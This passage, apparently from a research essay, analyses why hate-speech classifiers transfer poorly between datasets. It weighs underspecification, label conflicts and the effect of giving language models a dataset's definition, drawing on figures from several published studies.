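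A serious weakness of this test is that it counts only the hateful posts a classifier catches, so a program that flagged everything would score 100%. The measure also favours broad definitions. In the example of definitions A and B, following the broader one gave a recall of 100% and following the narrower one gave 60%. Khurana and colleagues' own checks suggest that readiness to flag played a part. When they cut the hateful share of the Dynamically Generated Hate training set to 10%, the classifier trained on it did clearly worse on other datasets, whereas cutting the size of the set and keeping the balance made little difference. However, this classifier labelled most of the merely offensive test posts as harmless, so it was not flagging everything unpleasant. The conclusion that similar definitions are not linked to good transfer also comes from looking at six datasets without calculating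 a statistic, and a modest effect could easily have escaped notice.

Even so, the results suggest that differences between the datasets' stated definitions are not the main cause of failure. If a classifier misses simple examples of what its own dataset's definition covers, following that definition too closely can't fully explain its failures on other datasets. Under any version of the conflicting-labels explanation, a classifier trained on one dataset should also recognize posts in another that both definitions clearly cover, such as a call for violence against a minority.

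But annotators produce the labels, and the control group in Röttger and colleagues' experiment suggests that a short definition hardly constrains them. Two teams could publish similar definitions and mark quite different posts because their annotators filled the gaps differently. Similar definitions would then not help transfer, and the labels could still conflict. *DEFVERIFY* cannot exclude this because it compares definitions with models and checks the labels only through keyword searches. The direct test is to relabel the same posts under both schemes, but that is now difficult for most of these datasets. Of the six that Khurana and colleagues studied, only Dynamically Generated Hate had annotation guidelines they could use.

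## The explanation that training leaves the concept open

Suppose two teams used the same definition of hate speech and their annotators applied it without mistakes. A classifier trained on one team's posts could still fail on the other's, because a few thousand labelled posts usually fit more than one rule. The classifier might learn a definite rule that agrees with every training label but isn't the one the annotators had in mind.

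### Three rules that fit the same posts

In a hypothetical training set of four posts, X stands for a derogatory name for members of a religion. Three simple rules match all four labels. The slur rule flags any post that contains a slur, the person rule flags attacks on an individual, and the group rule flags attacks on a protected group.

| Post | Slur rule | Person rule | Group rule | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
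| "You're an X and you should all be deported" | flags | flags | flags | hateful |
| "My boss is an X, and they're all thieves" | flags | flags | flags | hateful |
| "The bus was late again" | passes | passes | passes | harmless |
| "What a goal last night" | passes | passes | passes | harmless |
| "Someone on the bus called me an X today" | flags | passes | passes | none (new post) |
| "My landlord is a lying crook" | passes | flags | passes | none (new post) |
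| "Muslims should be driven out of this country" | passes | passes | flags | none (new post) |

All three rules would score perfectly on a held-back test of posts like the first four. Of the three new posts, each rule flags exactly one, and no two rules flag the same one. If the annotators meant attacks on protected groups, a classifier that uses the slur rule gets two of the three new posts wrong.

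A thousand more training posts like the first four would not help narrow down which rule fits, but two labels of the right kind would. If annotators mark the bus complaint as harmless, the slur rule no longer fits, and if they mark the insult to the landlord as harmless, the person rule no longer fits either.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) give the standard account of this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. When those models behave differently on other data, the procedure cannot select the ones that do well there.

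They contrast underspecification with structural failure, where relying on the wrong feature improves a model's score on the training data. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. A network that ignored the ink would have scored worse on photographs from the same clinics, so any network that does well on them should have the same fault. With underspecification, a model without the fault would score just as well, and two models from the same procedure may have different faults.

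A standard model of epidemics shows how this can happen even when the model is exactly right. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this growth rate but not β or D themselves. Infections grow by about 10% a day both when β = 0.2 and D = 10 and when β = 0.6 and D = 2. But at the peak of the first epidemic about 15% of the population is infected at once, compared with 1.5% in the second. In simulations of this kind by D'Amour and colleagues, forecasts that fit the early data equally well differed by orders of magnitude at the peak.

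Their experiments with BERT are closer to hate speech detection. They pretrained BERT five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times on each of two tasks. In one task, the model decides which of two people a pronoun refers to, and accuracy across the 100 models stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then gave the models sentences about people in various professions and measured how closely the models' choices followed the real share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across models. In the other task, judging how similar two sentences are, it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

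Accuracy on the ordinary test was only weakly correlated with how much a model relied on gender (rank correlations of 0.08 and 0.21). Chance alone led some models to use this surface cue much more heavily than others. If hate-speech classifiers behave the same way, some training runs should transfer well and others badly.

### What Goodman and Kripke add

Nelson Goodman described a more extreme version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, every correct hate-speech label collected so far fits the concept "attacks a protected group and was written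 before 2030, or mentions football and was written later".

Goodman argued that any finite set of examples fits many rules, so the choice among them depends partly on prior preferences. He thought people prefer words that have worked well in past predictions. A classifier's preferences come from its architecture, its pretraining and how researchers fine-tune it. Goodman's argument already implies that hate-speech labels fit many rules. It is more useful to ask whether training produces the same rule every time, and whether that rule is the one people wanted.

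In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Kripke asks what fact about this person makes it true that they meant addition, and he doesn't find one in their past answers. He argues that the answers they would give in future don't help either, because some of those answers would be mistakes.

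If annotators have never considered attacks on dominant groups, perhaps nothing in their labels or their thinking determines whether such attacks count as hate speech. In that case, a classifier can't be wrong about what they meant. A trained classifier has a fixed verdict on every possible post, but researchers can't tell from its verdicts alone whether a false alarm is a mistake about hate speech or a correct application of some other rule. They need a definition from outside the classifier to compare those verdicts with.

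### Forty retrainings of one classifier

Researchers call the set of models that do about as well as some reference model the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, define it as

R(ε, h_ref) = { h in H : Err(h) ≤ (1 + ε) × Err(h_ref) }

Here H contains every model with a given architecture, h_ref is the reference model, Err is the share of training posts that a model gets wrong, and ε is how much higher a model's error may be than the reference model's. A large Rashomon set does no harm if its members agree on the posts that matter. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) therefore distinguishes the Rashomon set, which concerns only how well models fit familiar data, from underspecification, which also concerns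 how they behave on unfamiliar data.

Nobody can list the whole set for a large network, so Gomez and colleagues sampled it by retraining. They first compared eight toxicity classifiers popular on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The most accurate was a version of RoBERTa with about 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on ToxiGen. They repeated its fine-tuning 40 times on 4,601 human-labelled ToxiGen statements, changing only the random seed.

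They chose ε = 0.016. The reference model's training error was 4.0%, so a retrained model could have a training error of at most about 4.06%. Of the 40 retrained models, 35 met this limit. On held-back ToxiGen statements, the retrained models' accuracy ranged from 83.4% to 86.8%.

They then ran the 35 models on test posts from ToxiGen and three other datasets. For 34.2% of the posts, at least two of the models classified the post differently. Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who decides a third of cases by flipping a coin. They argue that it violates the right to free expression, since whether a post stays up can depend on an arbitrary number.

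The coin comparison overstates the disagreement, because the models rarely split evenly. The researchers estimate that about 14% of the models take one side on a contested post and 86% take the other, or roughly 5 against 30. The 34.2% also depends on the number of models, since adding a model can create conflicts but not remove them. Average pairwise disagreement, the share of posts on which two randomly chosen models differ, was 8.3% and is a better measure for comparing datasets.

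They repeated the experiment with a smaller RoBERTa model trained on Jigsaw, a large collection of online comments. They retrained it 20 times and kept 16 of the resulting models. These conflicted on 23.9% of posts, and any two of them disagreed on an average of 6.9%. The conflict rate also varied with the target of abuse. The ToxiGen models conflicted on about 35% of posts about LGBTQ people and about 30% of misogynist or misandrist posts, and the differences between targets were larger for the Jigsaw models.

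Gomez and colleagues tested whether the models conflict only where people do by separating the posts on which all annotators agreed from those on which at least one dissented. The models conflicted more often on the disputed posts, although their training data contained only the majority verdict. But they also conflicted on the unanimous posts, at rates shown only in a chart, without exact values. Disagreement about the concept can't easily explain those conflicts.

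Unanimity does not always mean that a case is clear, however. ToxiGen and HateXplain have three annotators per post. If 80% of people would call a post toxic, all three annotators will still agree 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of the time. Unanimity is stronger evidence of a clear case in the chart's set of Wikipedia comments, which had at least eight annotators each.

### How much of the error changes with the seed

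These experiments show that the seed affects individual verdicts. A simple calculation on the same data can test whether it also explains poor transfer.

When two models disagree about a post that has only two possible labels, exactly one of them is wrong. Call their rate of disagreement D. If the models have equal error rates, each is wrong alone on D/2 of the posts, and the rest of their errors are errors they both make:

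shared error = error − D/2

The reference model's accuracy on Dynamically Generated Hate is 58.1%, so its error is 41.9%. Pairwise disagreement there is 8.4%. If the retrained models are about as accurate as the reference, two of them share errors on 41.9 − 8.4/2 = 37.7% of the posts, so only about 4 of the 42 points of error change with the seed. The table gives the same calculation for all four datasets.

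| Test dataset | Posts with any conflict | Pairwise disagreement | Reference model's error | Error that two models share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (home) | 28.6% | 6.8% | 16.6% | 13.2% |
| HateXplain | 31.9% | 8.4% | 32.2% | 28.0% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 34.4% | 8.7% | 35.9% | 31.6% |
| Dynamically Generated Hate | 34.1% | 8.4% | 41.9% | 37.7% |

Error is 25.3 points higher on Dynamically Generated Hate than on ToxiGen. Of that increase, 24.5 points come from the part of the error that the models share and 0.8 from the part that changes with the seed. Two models disagree on 8.4% of the posts in Dynamically Generated Hate. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 2 × 0.419 × 0.581 = 49%.

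The assumption about accuracy affects the total error but not the part that depends on the seed. If the retrained models did better or worse than the reference on Dynamically Generated Hate, that part would still be half of 8.4%. Two models that disagree on 8.4% of posts also cannot differ by more than 8.4 points in accuracy. If the seed determined whether a model learned a good rule or a bad one, some pairs of runs should differ by much more than that, and the average should be higher.

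Shubeli and colleagues provide a smaller piece of evidence for the same conclusion. As a baseline, they trained three BERT classifiers on different random resamples of one dataset and averaged their predicted probabilities on another. If each classifier had its own faults, averaging should have removed many of them, but mean AUC rose only from 0.672 for a single classifier to 0.688.

The simple version of the underspecification explanation, in which luck decides whether a classifier transfers, fits these data poorly. The cause of the shared errors is less clear. All 35 models may rely on the same surface cue. The two datasets' labels may also conflict, because ToxiGen's annotators rated how harmful a statement would be if a person or an AI system wrote it, whereas Dynamically Generated Hate covers abuse aimed at group characteristics. Gomez and colleagues point out that their tests mix definitions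 in this way.

The 35 models may also agree because they all call most unfamiliar posts harmless, as Wang and colleagues' probes did with malicious requests. They could then agree without having much of a rule in common. About 44% of the posts in the copy of Dynamically Generated Hate used to test them are hateful, so a program that never flags anything would be right about 56% of the time, close to the reference model's 58%. The models' flag rates on each dataset would show whether this explanation is correct, but the published results don't include them.

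### What changing the seed leaves out

A defender of the underspecification explanation can reply that 35 runs sample only a tiny fraction of the models that fit the data. The runs shared an architecture, a training set and every setting except the seed. They also started from the same RoBERTa model, which other researchers had already trained to detect toxic language. If that model had flaws, all 40 runs started with them.

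Evidence supports this reply. D'Amour and colleagues call retraining with new seeds a conservative check that can find underspecification but can't show its full extent. In their BERT experiments, the results depended on the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed. Models from the same pretraining run clustered together, especially on the pronoun task, and some clusters relied on gender much more than others. Gomez and colleagues did not vary the pretraining.

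Teney and colleagues go further and force models apart. They note that different starting values do not always produce significantly different models, so they train several at once and penalise them for using the same features. For each training image x, they compute each model's input gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the image would alter the model's output the most. For every pair of models, they add a term to the loss:

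cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x))

The similarity score is 1 when both models respond to the same change in the image and 0 when they respond to changes in perpendicular directions. The ordinary loss still rewards each model for getting the labels right, so training favors models that are accurate for different reasons.

An image has so many pixels that two models could satisfy this penalty by responding to different kinds of meaningless noise and still classify every real picture the same way. Teney and colleagues therefore add another penalty that keeps each gradient close to the ways natural images vary.

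In one experiment, three models that learned to answer questions about pictures gave identical answers to most of the training and validation questions while relying on different parts of the image. On real image datasets, the researchers found many more than two usable sets of features. These experiments show that a model can do a task accurately in several different ways, some of which no ordinary training run would find, and that its accuracy may not reveal which one it uses. They don't show that the same is true of hate speech. A word can't be changed by a small amount, so the method would have to work on the numbers that represent words.

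Cheremetiev and colleagues' comparison of two systems trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus already provides a cruder test with hate speech. LAHN and NV-Embed scored within a point of each other on that dataset, but NV-Embed scored 23 points higher on Dynamically Generated Hate. The training labels evidently fitted at least two quite different rules, so they don't settle which concept a classifier learns. Here, that depended on the choice of system. This isn't strictly underspecification as D'Amour and colleagues define it, because they hold the type of model fixed.

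Taken with the retraining results, this suggests that the labels don't fully determine which concept a classifier learns, but that a given training procedure mostly does, with nearly the same result each time. A team that retrains its classifier with ten seeds and gets ten similar results could easily make the mistake of concluding that its data, rather than the pretrained model, had determined the concept.

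### Would better data repair transfer?

If training reliably picks a surface cue from among several rules that fit, the underspecification and no-concept explanations begin to describe the same event. They still differ in how fixing the classifier would affect its accuracy on the original dataset. If the cue predicts that dataset's labels better than the concept does, giving up the cue lowers accuracy there. In Waseem and Hovy's data, for instance, removing 25 topic words lowered macro-F1 on held-out tweets by about 6 points. If the data merely fail to separate the rules, a classifier with the right rule would be just as accurate on the original dataset, and adding a modest number of posts that the rules would label differently should also repair transfer to other datasets.

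#### Contrasting posts

Teney and colleagues list altered copies of examples among the kinds of data that can help a model generalise to unfamiliar inputs. Dynamically Generated Hate is the closest hate speech training set to this, since its annotators often changed a post just enough to reverse its correct label. A rule that depends only on what the two versions share must misclassify one of them.

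As the explanation predicts, classifiers trained on this dataset transferred best in Khurana and colleagues' tests, and they were the only ones that mostly followed their own dataset's definition. Their mistakes over the word "white" also fit the explanation, because the training posts contained too few harmless uses of it. But those tests can't isolate the effect of the contrasting posts, partly because the dataset also had balanced classes. A cleaner experiment would keep the topics, size and class balance fixed and vary only whether the posts come in contrasting pairs.

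Mixing datasets should also help, since a cue that works in one dataset may fail in another. Shubeli and colleagues trained BERT on two of their three datasets and tested it on the third, which gave a mean AUC of 0.731, compared with 0.672 after training on a single dataset. When they cut the combined training set to the size of the largest single one, the mean AUC was still 0.725, so most of the gain came from variety rather than extra posts. The improvement is real but small, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.73 still transfers badly.

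#### A few labels from the new dataset

The same study also measured how many labels from the target dataset it takes to restore performance. In one set of experiments, BERT trained only on human labels for randomly chosen posts. In another, BERT also trained on LLaMA-3's confident labels for target posts. The table shows AUC averaged over the six transfers.

| Human labels from the target dataset | Human labels only | Human labels plus LLaMA-3's labels |
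|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.672 | 0.861 |
| 200 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| 1,000 | 0.852 | 0.882 |
| 2,000 | 0.891 | 0.899 |

With human labels alone, the first 200 bring more than two fifths of the improvement that 2,000 bring. We would expect this fast start if BERT already had several candidate rules and needed only a few labels to choose between them. But choosing between a handful of rules shouldn't take 2,000 labels, and the scores are still rising at that point, so BERT seems to be learning new things about the target posts as well. How much of the loss the 2,000 labels make up is uncertain, because the study has no score for a BERT classifier trained on the whole target dataset.

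LLaMA-3 received a general question about hate speech and two examples from outside the three datasets, so its labels did not come from the target team's labelling scheme. Training on these labels still raised BERT's AUC by 0.189, 86% of the gain from 2,000 human labels. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on posts of the target kind and did not require the target team's own labels. This counts against conflicting labels as the main cause of failure in these six transfers.

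LLaMA-3's training data may have included the benchmarks, which would weaken the argument. But on ToxiGen, with the statements that matched OLMo-7B's pretraining text removed, OLMo's labels still raised BERT's mean AUC from 0.632 to 0.839. AUC also doesn't measure where a classifier draws the line between hateful and harmless, so two schemes could rank posts in the same order and still have different thresholds.

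If the repair gave a classifier a better concept rather than a new set of cues, the improvement should extend beyond the target posts. The study mostly tested each adapted classifier on posts from the same pool as its new labels, but HatEval allows a partial check because its official test portion differs from the portion that supplied the labels. Even after adaptation with LLaMA-3's labels and 2,000 human ones, both classifiers that moved to HatEval lost about 0.2 AUC on the official test. LLaMA-3, with no training on HatEval, fell only from 0.799 to 0.763, so a harder test explains little of the drop. In this case at least, the new labels seem to have taught BERT the cues of one more set of posts, as the no-concept explanation predicts.

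## What happens when a language model is given the definition

The classifiers in the previous sections had to learn what counts as hate speech from labelled examples. A language model that follows instructions can instead use the definition in its prompt. Researchers can therefore give one model a different definition for each dataset without retraining it, and the model can't learn which topics or authors correlate with the label in a particular training set.

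Giving a language model a dataset's definition helps to separate the explanations for cross-dataset failure. If the datasets' labels conflict, a dataset's own definition should help more than another dataset's. If the labelled examples don't settle what the concept is, the definition should make models agree more. If a model can't connect the definition with the posts, adding it should change little. A low score is still ambiguous, because published definitions often describe their own dataset's labels badly.

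Earlier work used definitions as a training aid. In *Define Your Terms*, Nghiem, Gupta and Morstatter (2024) gave RoBERTa the definition of each label along with the training posts. The model reached at least 75% of its maximum F1 on four datasets with under a tenth of the training data. But they left the definition blank at test time, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model will follow a rule it hasn't been trained on.

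### The concept a model starts with

When a prompt defines hate speech, both that definition and whatever notion of hate speech the model acquired in training can affect its answer. To expose the notion acquired in training, Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, deliberately gave no definition. They tested seven systems on over 1.3 million synthetic sentences: moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective, and the general models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Each of the 958,500 hateful sentences combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups, one of 55 hostile phrases and, in most cases, a call to exclude or harm the group. The other sentences were positive or neutral. Every group appeared with the same hostile phrases, so sentence form can't explain why some groups' scores were higher than others'.

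The average score for hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. This range exaggerates the disagreement because the systems don't share a scale, and a score of 0.5 from one might lead to the same decision as 0.9 from another. Comparing two groups within each system is more informative, and the table does this for the six systems with published averages for both groups.

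| System | Hate against Christians | Hate against "woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Mistral moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |

Nearly every definition protects religion, and few protect political outlook. OpenAI's service distinguishes sharply between the two and Mistral's barely does, so the systems differ on a point that also divides the datasets' definitions. The systems also treat slurs differently. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence praising the group, while other systems seemed to judge the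 sentence by its overall sentiment.

In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez tested whether a model's own notion of toxicity affects its accuracy. They asked nine models questions such as "In your own words, what makes content toxic?" They then used six embedding models to measure how close each answer was in meaning to the definitions from six toxicity datasets, including Davidson's. A model's familiarity with a definition is the average of the six embedding models' measurements for that definition.

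Across the 54 pairs of model and dataset, familiarity had a partial correlation of 0.41 with accuracy when the prompt contained no definition. The partial correlation removes average differences between datasets, so it reflects whether the models whose accounts best match a dataset's definition also do best on that dataset. A separate test of whether the models were remembering the datasets gave each model the first 40% of a post and measured how well it reproduced the rest. Three versions of this measure had partial correlations with accuracy between −0.15 and −0.19, so memory doesn't seem to explain the result.

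A correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17% of the variation within datasets (0.41² = 0.17). The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.15 to 0.62, and the 54 pairs come from only nine models. How a model describes toxicity may not match how it classifies posts. Still, the correlation is some evidence that the models have different concepts of toxicity and that the differences affect their verdicts.

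### How much the right definition changes

Casanova and colleagues used five of the datasets in their main experiments, with 1,000 posts from each. Average accuracy rose from 80.3% with no definition to 82.0% with the dataset's own definition. AUC hardly changed, from 0.868 to 0.864, which suggests that the definitions mostly moved the threshold for flagging a post and did little to improve how the models ranked posts.

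The definitions narrowed the models' accuracy range from 76.7%-83.3% to 80.1%-83.3%, as the underspecification explanation predicts. But the range narrowed mainly because the weakest models improved, and two models with equal accuracy can still make different mistakes.

The study's main measure is the rescue rate:

rescue rate = errors that a new prompt corrects / errors made with no definition or examples

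The overall rate was 34.8%, and for individual models it ranged from 27.8% to 44.2%. These figures pool several kinds of prompt, including some that contained another dataset's definition, so they don't isolate the effect of the right one. We can estimate that effect from other results in the study. The right definition changed 11.3% of verdicts and raised accuracy by 1.7 points. With two labels, every changed verdict either corrects an error or creates one, so

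corrected + created = 11.3 and corrected − created = 1.7

This means the right definition corrected the models' verdicts on 6.5% of posts and made them wrong on another 4.8%. The models had been wrong on 19.7% of posts, so the definition corrected about 33% of their errors, close to the pooled figure, and reversed about 6% of their correct verdicts.

An "error" here is a disagreement with the dataset's label, which may be wrong. If 5% of all the labels are wrong and the models judged those posts correctly, about a quarter of the models' "errors" are correct verdicts that a good definition should not change. Casanova and colleagues repeated the analysis on a version of the Jigsaw comments that its makers had designed to reduce bias against identity groups, and rescue rates there were between 24.9% and 38.2%. That bias is therefore an unlikely cause, but the remaining labels may still be wrong.

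The models also rated their confidence in each verdict from 0 to 100. New prompts corrected 51.8% of the errors made with a confidence of 60 to 70, but only 20.8% of those made above 90. Prompting the models repeatedly didn't help much. In a separate test on 100 errors per model and dataset, the researchers showed each model its earlier answers and added a few labelled examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider. The share of errors corrected rose from 7.5% after the examples to 16.3% after the definition and 18.7% after the request.

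Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, report similar resistance to written policies. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B whether to remove or allow 500 tweets from the Davidson dataset, first with no policy and then with a permissive or a strict one. The permissive policy, which removed only explicit dehumanisation based on protected characteristics, reversed 50.9% of Llama's removals and 73.4% of Mistral's. The strict policy, which removed anything offensive, reversed 48.0% of Llama's decisions to allow a tweet and 58.1% of Mistral's.

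These figures overstate the models' resistance. Barreto and colleagues count the permissive policy as conflicting with a model's first decision whenever the model removed the tweet, but the policy would also remove some of those tweets. Of the 500 tweets, 150 carry the hate speech label, and a model that keeps removing the dehumanising ones is following the policy correctly. The same problem arises under the strict policy when a model keeps allowing harmless tweets.

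### Definitions from other datasets

To check whether models use the definitions they are given, Casanova and colleagues also tested each dataset with definitions from elsewhere. Two were narrow and required an attack on someone's identity, while the broadest covered rudeness or taunts in online games. With the narrow definitions, the models flagged too few posts, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and with the broadest they flagged too many, by 9 to 13 points. On comments from Fox News articles, accuracy was 78.4% with Davidson's definition of hate speech but 61.6% with the gaming definition.

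The wording of the definition affects the models' verdicts but had almost no effect on their stated confidence. Average confidence was 87.0 with no definition, 88.1 with the right one and between 85.0 and 90.6 with the wrong ones. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since the models may have been reporting their confidence that a post met the definition they were given. But an operator who pastes in the wrong policy will get no warning from the confidence scores.

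One of the wrong definitions, from the Fox News dataset, has an average accuracy of 82.6%, slightly above the 82.0% for the right ones, but the two averages cover different posts. Only the 82.0% includes the Fox News comments, which are among the harder posts in the study.

### Which parts of a definition matter

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, broke 20 definitions into their elements to see which ones make a difference. They found 14, including the target, the characteristic under attack, possible consequences, exceptions, and a statement that hate can be implicit. They combined these elements into new definitions, wording each shared element identically, and tested them with three small models on three datasets. Each test set had 3,901 posts, 68% of them hateful. The table gives macro-F1. The "best assembled" rows overstate the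 method's performance because they show the best of 17 definitions, chosen by their scores on the same posts.

| Model | Definition in the prompt | HateCheck | Dynamically Generated Hate | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 84.8 | 72.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | the dataset's own | 76.7 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | best assembled | 80.1 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 78.6 | 56.1 | 79.1 |
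| Mistral-7B | the dataset's own | 75.1 | 53.8 | 77.1 |
| Mistral-7B | best assembled | 81.7 | 62.2 | 78.2 |
| Flan-T5-XL | none | 72.2 | 61.0 | 74.2 |
| Flan-T5-XL | the dataset's own | 76.0 | 62.4 | 74.8 |
| Flan-T5-XL | best assembled | 76.3 | 64.2 | 75.5 |

Including the dataset's own definition lowered the score in five of the nine cases, including all three for Mistral, and raised it in four. The 84.8 on HateCheck with no definition may be inflated, since Melis and colleagues suspect that the test was in Llama's training data. Excluding that case, gains and losses are still about equally common and mostly small.

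Individual elements sometimes worked as intended. When the definition included a note that some offensive statements are not hate speech, Mistral's error rate on harmless but misleading HateCheck cases fell from 34.8% to 23.3%, although it missed more of some kinds of hate. Mentioning implicit hate lowered its error rate on the less direct kinds from 18.8% to 15.7%. Wording also mattered. The Measuring Hate Speech definition has the same elements as the basic assembled one, but Llama scored 74.2 with the first and 70.7 with the second.

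### Asking ten questions instead of one

A model might understand the parts of a definition and still combine them badly. Girón and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking the model ten separate yes-or-no questions instead of asking whether a post is hate speech. The questions included whether the post targets a protected group, contains a slur, dehumanises anyone, threatens harm, or only quotes someone else. The model answered each question without seeing its other answers. A decision tree trained on a dataset's labels then combined the ten answers into a verdict through a short series of branches that a person can read.

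They compared splitting the question into ten prompts with asking it directly, using eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained the tree only on datasets other than the one being tested. Mistral-24B's AUC rose from 0.625 to 0.802 on HateXplain, from 0.686 to 0.796 on Measuring Hate Speech and from 0.877 to 0.956 on HateCheck. Most of the other models also improved on most datasets, but the smallest one improved little or got worse. Splitting up the question may not explain all of the improvement, because each of the ten prompts also included an explanation and worked examples, while the direct prompt had neither.

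Girón and colleagues also report that the checklist transfers better than fine-tuning, but this depends on their measure. They divide the AUC on a new dataset by the AUC on the training dataset, which favours a method that scores poorly on the training dataset. Gemma-3-27B with the checklist, trained on Measuring Hate Speech, scored 0.846 on that dataset and averaged 0.870 on four others. The fine-tuned version scored 0.913 and 0.889, so it had a lower ratio despite the higher AUC on both the training dataset and the new ones. Over all 24 combinations of model and training set, the checklist had the higher average AUC on new datasets in only eight. Its largest advantage was for Mistral-24B trained on HateXplain, which averaged 0.901 on new datasets with the checklist and 0.658 when fine-tuned. On the same training set, the smallest model, Llama-3 1B, did worse with the checklist, averaging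 0.569 compared with 0.788 when fine-tuned.

The trees relied on mostly the same questions regardless of which dataset the labels came from, mainly those about dehumanisation, threats, slurs, endorsement and incitement. This is some evidence against the idea that the datasets label fundamentally different things. The question about protected targets had little influence, although nearly every definition requires one. Girón and colleagues suggest that dehumanisation already implies a target, so the separate question adds little.

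The smaller questions also have vague boundaries. When asked whether a post contained a slur, Mistral-24B answered yes for one that called the writer's opponents "lunatics". It also answered yes for a tweet containing the variant of a racial slur that many African Americans use casually. The annotators had marked that tweet harmless. The researchers call this label a clear mistake, but the annotators may have read the word as ordinary in-group speech.

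### The same sentence about a different group

If a model applies a single concept, its verdict shouldn't depend on which protected group a sentence attacks. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested this with 421 HateCheck templates, 325 of them hateful. Each template was filled in with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. In September 2026, Wang and Song ran four inexpensive models from Chinese developers and asked each for a verdict and a reason. Across all of HateCheck, all four had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall on hateful and on harmless statements) of at least 95%.

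Each hateful template counts as 1 if the model missed the version about women and 0 if it didn't. Subtracting the share of the other six versions that the model missed gives its excess for that template. A model that missed the version about women and one other has an excess of 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. The average excess over all the hateful templates was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview, 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. The fourth model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, missed only two statements about women.

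In explaining its verdicts, Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. It gave similar contrasting reasons for 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women but caught the version about at least one other group. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, so these reasons are better evidence of an inconsistent standard than of its cause.

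Ordinary English usage may also explain some of the contrast. "That woman" is a common way to refer to one person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to a group, so a reader could reasonably find the second more pointed. This can't explain every case, since Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening."

Wang and Song then added HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek. Neither change was statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a real reduction of up to about 4 points. The definition had a clearer effect on immigrants, whom it doesn't list. Hy4's excess for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and the model missed 13 statements it had caught before, on the grounds that immigrants weren't on the list.

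Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, found something similar with slurs that the targeted community has reclaimed. Stating a definition changed models' justifications more than their decisions. Verdicts can also depend on the speaker as well as the target. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, found that marking the speaker's ethnicity flipped some verdicts, though larger models were more robust.

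### A fixed concept or a shifting one?

These results support two readings. The first is that models have a fairly stable concept of hate speech that instructions do little to change. The best evidence is that giving models the right definition left about two thirds of errors uncorrected and barely changed AUC. Wang and Song's four models also shared a concept that differed from the benchmark's. All four misjudged the same 26 statements, where about three would be expected by chance. Of the 26, 24 were abuse with no protected target, such as "You are human garbage," which the models labeled hateful and HateCheck does not.

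On the other reading, the concept changes with the definition's wording and the group targeted. The wrong definitions changed how many posts the models flagged, Llama's scores differed between two wordings of the same elements, and the gap for women appeared when only the group's name changed.

The two readings can both be true, because models seem to rank posts from bad to worse in a fairly fixed order, and a definition mainly changes how bad a post must be before they flag it. The gap for women doesn't fit this explanation neatly, but it is small compared with how consistent the same models are across groups. Even Hy4, the least consistent, gave the same verdict for all seven groups on about 90% of the hateful templates.

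Giving a model a dataset's own definition helps little, which is the most telling result for transfer between datasets. If stated rules explained the differences between datasets, supplying the right rule should have removed much of the error. The labels may still conflict in ways that no definition covers. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) supplemented a written policy for HateXplain with a detailed playbook of decision rules, learned from labelled posts with the help of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Macro-F1 on the three classes was still only 68.4.

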